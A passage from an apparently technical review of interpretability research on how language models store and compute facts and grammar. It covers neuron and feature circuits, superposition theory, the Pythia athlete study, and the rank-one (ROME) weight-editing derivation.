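| The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
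| The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

For each kind, Arora and colleagues computed the scores on 300 pairs and tested the circuits on 40 others. The hundredfold difference in size is more striking because there were fewer coordinates of m than neurons to choose from. But preserving one neuron's effect can require keeping many coordinates, since its output vector is spread over them. The difference was also about a hundredfold in Gemma 2 2B, and the larger Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern.

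The unit of analysis also affected where the behaviour appeared to be. The highest-scoring coordinates of m were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons were spread more evenly through the model. Someone who traced agreement only in coordinates of m could easily conclude that it happens at the very end of the model.

These results count against splitting m along its coordinates, but not against restoring m as a whole, as causal tracing does, because doing so keeps all the neurons' contributions together.

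### A better attribution score

At first, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. Arora and colleagues had scored the units with integrated gradients, which can be noisy in deep networks. They closed the gap by switching to relevance patching (RelP).

RelP scores a neuron by multiplying the change in its activation between the two sentences by a single gradient. It computes this gradient in a simplified copy of the model, where the attention weights, the divisors used in normalisation and the effect of each gate's nonlinearity are fixed at their values for the given sentence. A gated neuron in this copy still multiplies two numbers that both depend on the input. Suppose these are 3 and 2, giving an activation of 6. Multiplying each number by its own gradient and adding the results gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12, which is twice the activation,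 so RelP halves the gradient at this step. The simplified copy is used only to compute scores, and the circuits are tested in the original model.

With RelP, about 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Circuits of autoencoder features did about equally well for their size. But an autoencoder doesn't reproduce the layer's output exactly, so a circuit of features, unlike a circuit of neurons, may also have to include an error term that nobody can interpret.

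The connections between the neurons were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach 80% faithfulness. The mechanism can therefore be hard to understand even when the list of neurons is short.

Agreement is also a favourable case for finding neurons. Almost every sentence in the training text requires the model to tell singular from plural, while the location of the Space Needle comes up far less often. One neuron in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages. The model may have developed dedicated neurons for grammatical number during training, but not for each fact.

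### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which requires the model to connect Dallas with Texas and Texas with Austin. Researchers at Anthropic had already traced this question in another model, using learned features.

In the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues kept every neuron responsible for at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely next tokens. They left out 12 neurons that are active on almost any text. From the resulting 257 neurons, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in an earlier project.

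| Group | Neurons | Examples of what they respond to or promote |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 6 | "capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| state | 6 | "state" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| say a capital | 4 | phrases about capitals |
| say Austin | 3 | in one case, words ending in "un" |

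The researchers then multiplied the activations in each group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas neurons, for example, the model named the capitals of other states.

They tested one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, on all 50 questions in their dataset. In most of the examples, scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The neuron strongly influences what kind of answer the model gives, but it has the same role for many states, so it can't by itself store the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin.

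None of the labels suggests a neuron reserved for one fact. Even the "Dallas" neurons respond to other places in Texas. The 23 neurons fall into neat groups partly because Arora and colleagues chose them for their descriptions. The groups don't explain the roles of the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that better ways of grouping and describing them are needed.

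### Do the same neurons recur?

A circuit for one question might be small only because each question uses different neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, school science questions and the task with John and Mary. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as the circuit, once using whole feed-forward layers and attention heads as the units and once using neurons. A task's shared circuit was the set of units found in the circuits of at least half its examples.

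| Scoring method | Median share of an example's circuit that is shared: layers and heads | The same share: neurons |
|---|---|---|
| version of integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |

Neurons therefore seem to recur much less than larger components. But 10% of the neurons in these models is about 23,000 to 35,000 per example, so if 4% of those recur, that is still roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons, several times the 200 that were enough for agreement. The low percentages are compatible with a small core of neurons that a task uses repeatedly. Removing the shared neurons generally did more damage, relative to removing random ones, than removing the shared layers and heads did.

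Circuits made of larger components were also much less specific to their tasks than neuron circuits. With the version of integrated gradients used, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits for different tasks consisted largely of the same feed-forward layers, so we learn little about what a layer does for a task by finding that the task needs it. Neuron circuits overlapped only when tasks were closely related.

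Changing the scoring method also changed which neurons were selected. For the same task, the two methods' circuits shared only 16% of their combined neurons. Different sets of neurons may produce the same behaviour, or one method may miss neurons that matter. Either way, a list of high-scoring neurons does not uniquely identify where the behaviour happens.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched for recurring groups of neurons without choosing the tasks in advance. They scored the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, linked neurons that scored high on the same prompts more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and divided the resulting network into groups. They then tested the groups on new prompts.

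One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing the group changed the probability of the model's top word by 0.42 on average, from an original average of 0.57. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons. Removing all of them except the group and four neurons that are active on most texts changed the probability by only 0.08, with the model's other layers still running normally. Removing any one of the six neurons alone had almost no effect, so a test of single neurons would have missed the group.

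On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of up to 128 neurons could account for what at least one layer contributed, and on 3.3% they could do so for at least twelve layers. The remaining contributions may depend on many neurons at once, or on small groups that the search failed to find.

The 13 groups that Shilov and colleagues present as examples cover grammar, common phrases, formatting, copying from the context and arithmetic. None concerns a fact about the world. This is weak evidence that facts lack such groups, because the search looks for neurons that work together on many prompts, and a given fact may come up only a few times even in ten million prompts.

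### Addition in layers and in neurons

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, measured both layers and neurons on another task, adding two numbers from 0 to 99. Most of their detailed work was on GPT-J, which answered 80.5% of the 10,000 problems correctly.

To find the important layers, the researchers changed the first number in the prompt, then restored feed-forward outputs at the end of the prompt. Restoring 11 of the 28 feed-forward layers had 95% of the effect of restoring all of them. To find the important neurons, they estimated each neuron's effect from its gradient, kept the top 1% and set the others to their averages. With these 4,587 neurons, the model still completed 80% of the prompts.

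Addition seems more widely distributed when described as using 11 of 28 layers than as using 1% of neurons, because the layer count includes every neuron in a layer that has some important ones. Nearly three quarters of the selected neurons are in those 11 layers, which contain about 180,000 neurons in total. The percentages from the two tests are also not directly comparable, because the layer test measures how much of the correct answer's logit returns and the neuron test measures how many answers are right.

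The choice between these measures mattered within the neuron experiment too. Setting some neurons to their averages raised the correct answer's logit on average but lowered accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this helped a few prompts a lot and others not at all. Suppose the model gets two sums right, one easily and one narrowly. If setting a neuron to its average raises the correct logit by 3 on the easy sum and lowers it by 1 on the close one, the average rises by 1, but the model may now get the close one wrong. The change can also raise a wrong answer's logit more than the right one's. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not investigate the cause, and used accuracy to choose the number of neurons.

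Their analysis of individual neurons shows how one neuron can contribute to many sums. The input to a neuron's nonlinearity often rises and falls regularly as the numbers increase, most commonly with a period of 2, 5, 10 or 100. A neuron that follows the sum with a period of 10 responds the same way to sums of 17, 27 and 37. It can't identify 27 as the answer to 12 + 15 on its own, but it can help to do so in combination with neurons that have other periods.

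Arora and colleagues found similar neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. The influence of one neuron in layer 21 separated sums ending in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, yet its automatic description covers only a response to the word "and" before lists. The descriptions of the neurons in the Dallas circuit come from the same source, so they are also uncertain unless an intervention confirms them.

### Learned features and single neurons

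In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked how much learned features differ from neurons. A transcoder is a separate network trained to imitate a feed-forward layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature, like a neuron, has an input direction and an output direction, so we can check whether both match those of a single neuron.

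Many transcoder features closely match a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, such features accounted for 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second transcoder from a different random start, most of the features that reappeared were single-neuron matches in most of their training set-ups. These matches were much rarer in early layers.

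For 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers inspected the text that most activated the best transcoder feature and the best neuron. The feature responded to the intended phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the neuron almost never did. This matters for facts because many subjects have names of two or more words, such as "Space Needle". But Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself represents these phrases as separate items or the transcoder merely learned to pick them out.

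A concept can be spread over a few neurons in a similar way. When Gemma 3 4B was asked to translate the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 activated, all of which also respond to other things. Transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded to red more selectively. For that concept, the useful unit was larger than a neuron but much smaller than a layer.

### Features that change when a fact changes

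Even when a feature has a clear meaning, changing it alone may do little to a factual answer. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then looked for features that became active or inactive after the edit. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to all later layers, and kept it unchanged to compare the same features before and after.

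The features that disappeared included one for the Louvre in Paris and one for the French Revolution. Those that appeared included features for Rome, Roman antiquity and the papacy. So the edit changed related concepts as well as the two city names.

But a feature can change without mattering to the edit. Across 500 edits, 94% of the features in the edited model's graph counted as newly active. Friedman and Song therefore discarded changes no larger than those seen on prompts about unedited facts, which left 14%. Some of the remaining features recurred across a dozen unrelated edits, so they probably reflect the editing method rather than the particular fact.

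Friedman and Song tested the features' effects by changing their values in the unedited model. Changing one feature rarely moved the answer much, but changing a group did. Over 24 edits, activating the top 5% of newly active features raised the new answer's logit, measured relative to the average logit, by 9.98. Activating an equally large group chosen only for its influence on the answer raised it by 5.90. The two ways of choosing features suppressed the old answer about equally well, and with the filter for small changes, choosing by influence alone worked better.

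These results support treating a group of features as the unit for a fact. They don't show exactly how the original model stored the fact, because the edit may have created a new route to "Rome". The transcoder also described the edited model less well on prompts about the changed fact, so it may have missed part of that route.

### Training a model to have small circuits

None of these models was trained to make its neurons understandable. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models in which most weights had to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. This constraint makes a model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

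Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while keeping the error below a fixed level, replacing each removed component's value with its average. They measured the size of the remaining circuit by counting its connections. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

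In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for a double mark and negatively for a single one. An attention head then carries the type of mark to the end of the string. The whole circuit has nine connections.

Such neurons are also easier to label. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) used a language model to describe 14 neurons from one of these models and test the descriptions on new prompts. Twelve predicted their neuron's activity better than chance.

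For a given total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made the models worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. Even in the sparse models, some concepts were spread over several neurons that also had other functions, especially in the more complex tasks.

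Finding small circuits in a specially trained model doesn't show that an ordinary model uses the same ones. To connect the two, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with translators that convert its activations into those of an ordinary model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change, the ordinary model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They call the result preliminary, and they tested only the syntax of code, so the method hasn't been tested on facts.

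## How a layer can hold facts that no single neuron holds

If a model can recall more facts than it has neurons, it can't have a separate neuron for each fact, so at least some neurons must be used for several. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. Nobody has counted the facts it can recall, but ten facts about each of 50,000 people, places and works would make 500,000. *The Knowledge Microscope* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about Gemma 2 2B, which has about 230,000 neurons and was trained on about 2 trillion tokens of text.

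This counting argument doesn't rule out a model reserving neurons for a few things, as Qwen2.5-7B appears to do with its entity cells. Neurons could also be shared in an orderly way, with one neuron for "plays basketball" used for hundreds of players. Nor does a shortage of neurons imply a shortage of storage space. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has two input vectors and one output vector of 4,096 numbers each. That gives over 12,000 weights per neuron and about 5.6 billion across the model's feed-forward layers.

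### Overlapping patterns

In superposition, each item has its own pattern of activity across a layer's neurons, and the patterns overlap. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each item by activating two of them. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can represent six items. To check for an item, a later part of the network adds up the activations of that item's two neurons. When neurons 1 and 2 are active, their own item scores 2, the four items that use one of these neurons score 1, and the item that uses neurons 3 and 4 scores 0. A threshold between 1 and 2 picks out the right item.

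Switching off neuron 1 lowers the right item's score to 1, the same as two other items, so the network can no longer distinguish the three. The same happens to the other two items that use neuron 1. Someone who tested this layer one neuron at a time would find that every neuron matters for half the items and none is dedicated to a single item.

Superposition causes interference. If the layer represents the item on neurons 1 and 2 and the item on neurons 3 and 4 at the same time, all four neurons are active and all six items score 2, including the four that are absent. Facts may suffer less from this than other kinds of information. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Fact Finding* that a model never has to recall the sports of Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth at the same token, because the two names end at different tokens.

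Interference also shrinks as layers get wider. If each pattern is a random list of +1s and −1s over n neurons, the cosine between two patterns (0 if orthogonal, 1 if identical) is typically around 1/√n, which is 0.5 for four neurons and 0.008 for 14,336. At most n patterns can be exactly orthogonal, but the number that can be nearly orthogonal grows exponentially with n.

### Storing facts in a sum

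Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, worked out how many facts such overlapping patterns can hold. Their simplest memory is a single matrix. Let eₓ be the vector for subject x and uₓ the vector for its answer, all of length 1. The matrix is the sum

W = Σ uₓeₓᵀ

with one term per fact. Multiplying it by the vector of one subject gives

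Weₓ = uₓ + Σ (eᵧ · eₓ)uᵧ

where the sum runs over all the other subjects y. The output is the right answer plus a little of every other answer, in proportion to how much the subjects' vectors overlap. Recall succeeds if the output still has a larger dot product with the right answer than with any other.

If the subjects' vectors are orthogonal, the unwanted terms are zero, but a d-dimensional space can hold only d such vectors, so the matrix can store only d facts. With random vectors, the unwanted terms are small and largely cancel. Nichani and colleagues prove that the matrix can then store a number of facts proportional to its d² weights, up to logarithmic factors. For d = 4,096, that is some fraction of 16.8 million facts, compared with 4,096 for orthogonal vectors.

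A feed-forward layer with m neurons can do the same with about md weights. In the construction that Nichani and colleagues sketch, the input vectors wᵢ are random, and the output vector of neuron i is

vᵢ = (1/m) Σ h(wᵢ · eₓ)uₓ

where h is a fixed polynomial and the sum runs over all the facts. Every neuron's output vector therefore contains a share of every answer. When the layer adds up its neurons, the overlap between two subjects enters as a power, (eᵧ · eₓ)ᵏ. With k = 3, an overlap of 0.1 shrinks to 0.001, while the right answer keeps its full weight of 1. (The full proof uses a related but more technical construction.) They also trained small memories of both kinds by gradient descent, and the number of associations these could store grew as the theory predicts.

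In a wide layer built like this, switching off one neuron should weaken every fact very slightly and change hardly any answers, but removing the whole layer would erase all the facts.

A layer can also use dedicated neurons. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, built a layer with three neurons for every pairing of a subject with a possible answer, to simplify their analysis of a different question. With 1,000 subjects, 1,000 answers and ten relations, such a layer would need 3 million neurons to hold 10,000 facts. They note that a layer can be much smaller if the vectors don't have to be orthogonal.

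Nichani and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in an artificial recall task if it has enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights. A model with enough of both could store the facts in either, so the theory doesn't require them to be in feed-forward layers.

### Facts per parameter

The number of facts a network must store limits how small it can be. If each of F subjects can have any of V answers, there are V^F possible sets of facts, and telling them apart takes F log₂V bits. For 1,000 subjects with 1,000 possible answers each, that is about 10,000 bits, or ten per fact. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, the number of weights must grow at least as fast as F log V.

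Storing each fact in its own neuron is far from this limit. In Llama 3.1 8B, each fact would take 12,288 weights, and a model with a wider residual stream would need more weights to store the same information.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, cite earlier measurements in which trained language models stored facts at the optimal rate, apart from a constant factor. These measurements are better evidence against one neuron per fact than the counting argument. Doubling both the width of the stream and the number of neurons in each layer quadruples the weights but only doubles the neurons. A model with one neuron per fact would hold twice as many facts, while a model near the optimal rate would hold almost four times as many. But the measurements cover whole models, so they don't show which weights hold the facts.

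Dugan and colleagues tried to build layers that reach the limit. Their layer first converts the subject's vector into a short code whose length is proportional to log F, then expands the code into the answer's vector. The code can be short because random projections into a few dimensions keep a large set of vectors distinguishable. The layer needed 5 to 150 times fewer weights than the construction by Nichani and colleagues, and its size grew with the number of facts at the same rate as in layers trained by gradient descent.

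A simpler design from the same group, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, makes the sharing easy to see. Each neuron takes the dot products of the input with two random vectors and multiplies them. Its output vector is the sum of all the answers' vectors, each weighted by the neuron's activation on the matching subject. Such a layer needs no training. If the subjects' and answers' vectors are evenly spread, the margin by which the right answer beats any other is at least

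1 − C√(F log F / md)

where C is a constant. The 1 is the signal from the fact itself and the other term is interference from the rest. Quadrupling the number of weights halves the interference. Keeping the margin above zero requires md to grow as F log F, which matches the limit. The number of neurons m matters only through the product md, so a wider stream can make up for fewer neurons.

These results prove that a layer can hold facts efficiently without dedicated neurons. It is less clear whether trained layers work the same way. The best version by Garcia and colleagues, which fits its weights to the facts, needs 10 to 104 times fewer weights than the older construction, but still 6 to 10 times more than a layer trained by gradient descent on the same facts. Training evidently finds a more efficient solution. Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, any feed-forward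 layer can be rewritten as a memory of this general kind. Like the resemblance to a key-value memory, this result is about the algebra and doesn't show what a particular layer has stored.

It is also hard to make a transformer rely on a layer someone else has built. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues had to remove the residual connections and fix some of the attention matrices, since the model could otherwise bypass the layer or store the facts in its attention weights. Garcia and colleagues found that the margin must also be well above zero, because attention delivers only an approximate copy of the subject's vector.

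Once a one-layer transformer had learned to use a fact-storing layer, researchers could replace that whole layer with one holding a revised set of facts. With 10% of the facts changed, the model scored 0.999 out of 1 on a measure that combines performance on the new answers, the unchanged facts and reworded questions. Perplexity on other words rose by 2%. The facts are certainly in the fact-storing layer, but only because the researchers put them there.

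### A layer that selects facts stored elsewhere

A model can need a feed-forward layer to recall facts that the layer doesn't store. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, using one-layer transformers that learn random facts about N subjects, each with R relations, such as birthplace and occupation. The theories above fix the subjects' vectors, so the weights have to store the facts. Ravfogel and colleagues let training adjust both the vectors and the weights.

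Each subject's vector can provably hold the answers to all R questions in superposition, while a small feed-forward layer selects the answer to the question asked. The vector needs a length proportional to R log N. The limit on facts per parameter still applies, because the facts take up about as many numbers as before, now stored in the table of subject vectors.

Training produced solutions of this kind. One experiment used a feed-forward layer with only 64 neurons and up to 262,144 facts, made from eight relations and up to 32,768 subjects. The vector length needed for 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. When the researchers fixed the subjects' vectors at random values, the length needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects.

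The most direct test was to freeze a trained model, draw a new set of random facts, and compute subject vectors that encoded them. The frozen feed-forward layer reached substantial accuracy on the new facts, which it could not have done if it had been a table of the old ones. The models' mistakes were also consistent with the subject vectors encoding the facts. When the vectors were too short to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the errors were answers to a different question about the same subject, compared with 0.37% expected by chance.

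Removing this layer would stop the model from recalling the facts, and restoring the layer's output would let the model answer again, even though the facts are in the subjects' vectors.

It is not yet clear whether real models work this way. They usually split names into several tokens, so no single entry in the token table can hold everything about the Space Needle. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five pretrained models to predict answers from the vector at the last token of the subject. For people, the probes' mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first, rose from 0.44 at the input to 0.69 at the best layer. Some of the information must therefore be added as the vector passes through the network. As they acknowledge, this evidence is only correlational. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) also contrasts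 the two forms of memory, and suggests that facts held in the arrangement of vectors may be harder to edit.

### Searching for a lookup table in Pythia

If early layers build a vector for each name, some of their weights must connect "Michael Jordan" with basketball. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to explain, neuron by neuron, how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 32 layers, makes this kind of connection. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For each athlete, the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

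The Google DeepMind team first isolated the parts of the model that mattered. One attention head in layer 16 reads the sport from the last token of the name, so a linear classifier made from that head's weights could replace everything after it. The classifier also worked on much earlier layers.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| everything | 100% |
| classifier in place of the later layers | 98% |
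| classifier applied after layer 6 | about 90% |
| the same, without the text before the name or attention from layer 2 on | 85% |

The first two layers combine the first name and surname, roughly as a sum of two vectors. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6 then turn this sum into a vector from which one can read the sport. No layer does this alone, and accuracy improves gradually from one layer to the next.

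The task requires nonlinear neurons. If the layers computed a linear function f of the two names, then

f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

and any evidence for basketball from the two real players would carry over to the two invented ones. A neuron can avoid this by responding only to a combination. If it receives 1 for "Michael" and 1 for "Jordan", for example, ReLU applied to the sum minus 1 is positive only when both are present.

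The researchers' simplest hypothesis was that individual neurons detect such combinations and write out every fact the model stores about the person, with each name activating its own set of shared neurons. Google DeepMind tested three predictions of this hypothesis, and all three failed. One was that the five layers work independently, but recall got worse when what one layer passes to another was replaced with an average, especially for layer 2. Another was that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, including his college state and shirt number, the effects of removing each neuron were almost uncorrelated between facts. The only moderate correlation was between two facts whose answers are years.

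The remaining prediction was that neurons passing on the sport would combine the two names themselves. To measure how much a neuron responds to the combination, the team calculated

a(Michael Jordan) − a(other Michaels) − a(other Jordans) + a(other names)

where a is the average activation. With activations of 5, 1, 1 and 0, the result is 3. A neuron that merely adds up evidence from the two names, with 2, 1, 1 and 0, gets zero. In the typical neuron, only about 23% of this excess came from its own nonlinearity. The rest was already in its input, so earlier neurons had combined the names.

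The team's other hypothesis was that the first few of these layers scramble each name into a code unrelated to the codes of similar names, and that later layers look up the sport. If the early layers only scrambled names, they would hide the sport at first and treat known and unknown names alike. But probes could read the sport better after each layer, and known names produced larger outputs than unknown ones from the start. The layers did remove much of the linear relation between similar names, so a weaker version of the hypothesis could be true, but the researchers found it very hard to test.

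One neuron in layer 5 did have a clear role. It was more active for a baseball player than for another athlete in 89% of random pairs, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it responds to baseball players in general, so it can't on its own record that a particular person plays baseball. It also responded to unrelated text, such as "External" in "External Links".

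Nanda and colleagues think there may be little to find. Knowing one athlete's sport barely helps in guessing another's, so a network can memorise them without meaningful intermediate steps, by gradually improving a noisy version of the answer. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels and found them just as hard to interpret. They recommend treating the early layers as a black box and studying the vectors these layers produce. Nanda later called the project's results "fairly negative".

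The failed predictions are stronger evidence than the failure to find an explanation, because they rule out a specific arrangement. The study was also not an ideal test of superposition, because the five layers have about 50,000 neurons in total, enough that 1,500 facts wouldn't have to share any, though the model presumably uses these layers for many other facts too.

### Learned features as the unit

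If a fact is a pattern over many neurons, a unit that follows the pattern should affect the model's answer more than a single neuron does. Chen and colleagues tested this with features from sparse autoencoders in two Gemma 2 models, using the same facts as the original work on knowledge neurons. For each fact, they removed the selected features or knowledge neurons and measured what share of the right answer's probability was lost. They also scored how well a language model could predict when each unit would be active.

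| Unit | Probability lost, 2B | Probability lost, 9B | Interpretability, 2B | Interpretability, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| features of the stream after the feed-forward layer | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| features of the neurons' activations | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| features of the stream after attention | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| neurons | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The top row is not a fair comparison with neurons, because the stream contains what all the earlier layers have added. The features of the neurons' activations are a fairer comparison, and they still do much better than neurons. This is partly to be expected, because removing one feature changes many activations at once. But removing random directions lowered the probability by only 3% to 5%, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain the result. Reconstruction errors may account for some of the loss, because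 Chen and colleagues remove a feature by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction.

Arora and colleagues found that, for grammar, a better attribution score can make circuits of neurons about as small as circuits of features, so neurons are not always the worse unit of analysis.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether features respond only to the facts they were selected for. They chose facts from five relations, mixed them with other facts in varying proportions, and recorded the activity of the features and neurons linked to those relations. The features were nearly silent when none of the chosen facts were present and became more active as the share of chosen facts rose. The neurons were active throughout. Because the test groups facts by relation, it shows that features can distinguish kinds of fact, but not that any feature responds to only one fact.

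Sharing matters when one tries to delete a fact. Chen and colleagues taught the models 1,500 invented private facts, such as social security numbers, and then tried to erase them by setting weights to zero. The models answered only about 20% of unrelated questions correctly after the output vectors of selected neurons were erased, compared with about 70% when features were used to choose individual weights. The feature method erased fewer weights, which may explain some of the difference, but the damage from the neuron method is what one would expect if the neurons that help express a private fact also help express many other facts.

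## Rewriting facts in the weights

Rank-one model editing, or ROME, changes a model's weights, so the model keeps giving the new answer afterwards, whereas most of the interventions described so far change a value during only one run. Meng and colleagues introduced ROME alongside causal tracing to test their hypothesis that feed-forward layers in the middle of a model store facts about a subject. If such a layer stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, one should be able to replace "Seattle" with "Paris" there.

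### A matrix as a memory

A feed-forward layer's output is m = Wk, where the vector k lists the activations of the layer's neurons and the columns of the matrix W are those neurons' output vectors. In GPT-2 XL, each layer has 6,400 neurons and the residual stream has 1,600 coordinates, so W has about 10 million weights.

ROME treats W as a memory in which the key k is a pattern of activations across all 6,400 neurons and the value Wk is the output of the whole layer. In the earlier analogy, each neuron was a separate entry with its input vector as the key.

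Suppose W already links a set of keys, the columns of a matrix K, to a set of values, the columns of a matrix V. With many pairs, it can't reproduce every value exactly. Meng and colleagues assume that it comes as close as possible, in the sense that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

Now we want to add one more pair, with a key k\* for the subject and a value v\* that leads to the new answer. The edited matrix Ŵ should keep the error on the old pairs as small as possible, but it must satisfy Ŵk\* = v\* exactly. The standard method for minimising under a constraint introduces an unknown vector Λ, and the condition becomes

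ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk\*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. If we write C for KKᵀ, we get

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk\*ᵀ, and therefore Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ

Multiplying both sides by k\* and using the constraint then gives Λ:

Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The numerator is the difference between the output we want for the subject and the layer's current output. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

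Because V drops out, one can edit a layer without knowing what it stores. But this also makes the formula a weak test of the memory hypothesis. We get the same update if we ignore stored values and minimize the total squared change in the layer's output on the keys in K, while requiring k\* to produce v\*. The formula therefore works for any layer, whether or not its weights hold facts.

### How an edit affects other inputs

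For any other key k, the edit changes the layer's output by

(Ŵ − W)k = s(k) (v\* − Wk\*), where s(k) = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The number s(k) is 1 for the edited subject. Every other input receives the same change, scaled by its own s(k).

Take a layer with two neurons and two output coordinates, and let W and C both be the identity matrix. The layer then returns each key unchanged. We want the key k\* = (1, 0) to return v\* = (0, 1) instead. The difference v\* − Wk\* is (−1, 1), and the formula gives

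Ŵ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]]

The key (0, 1) still returns (0, 1) because it has no overlap with k\*. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which used to return itself, now returns (0, 1.4). Its s(k) is 0.6, so it receives 60% of the change meant for k\*. If k\* is the key for the Eiffel Tower and (0.6, 0.8) is the key for the Louvre, an edit that places the tower in Rome also shifts the output for the Louvre part of the way toward Rome.

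The matrix C reduces this kind of damage for the most common inputs. Suppose the first neuron's average squared activation is 4, the second's is 1, and the two are uncorrelated, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. For a subject with k\* = (1, 1), C⁻¹k\* is (0.25, 1), so the edit mainly changes the output vector of the second, less active neuron. A key that uses only the first neuron receives 20% of the change, compared with 50% if C were the identity.

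The formula also shows how editing a layer relates to editing a neuron. Column i of W is the output vector of neuron i, and the edit adds Λ times entry i of C⁻¹k\* to that column. If C⁻¹k\* has only one nonzero entry, the edit changes a single neuron's output vector, as in the first example, where the first neuron's output vector changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the second neuron's stayed the same. In a trained model, a name activates many neurons and their activations are correlated, so C⁻¹k\* will usually have thousands of nonzero entries. ROME then changes thousands of output vectors, all along the same direction.

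### Choosing the key and the value

To obtain k\*, Meng and colleagues run the model on short texts that end with the subject and average the activations at the subject's last token. The activations depend on what comes before the subject, so each text begins with a different string of words generated by the model. According to the appendix, they used 20 texts, half with five tokens before the subject and half with ten. Using the subject with no preceding text gave slightly worse edits.

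They estimate C from 100,000 activation vectors collected at all kinds of tokens in Wikipedia articles. Multiplying C by a constant doesn't change the edit.

The researchers find the value v\* by optimisation. They replace the layer's output at the subject's last token with a vector z, then adjust z for up to 20 steps to make "Paris" more likely after a prompt about the location of the Space Needle. During this search, they apply the penalty described earlier on changes to the continuation of "Space Needle is a". The weights stay fixed until the search ends.

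Much of the edit's success comes from this search. The optimisation finds a vector that leads the rest of the model to "Paris" before the weights change, so the update only has to make the layer produce that vector. The procedure does not require the layer to have originally supplied "Seattle".

### Results on CounterFact

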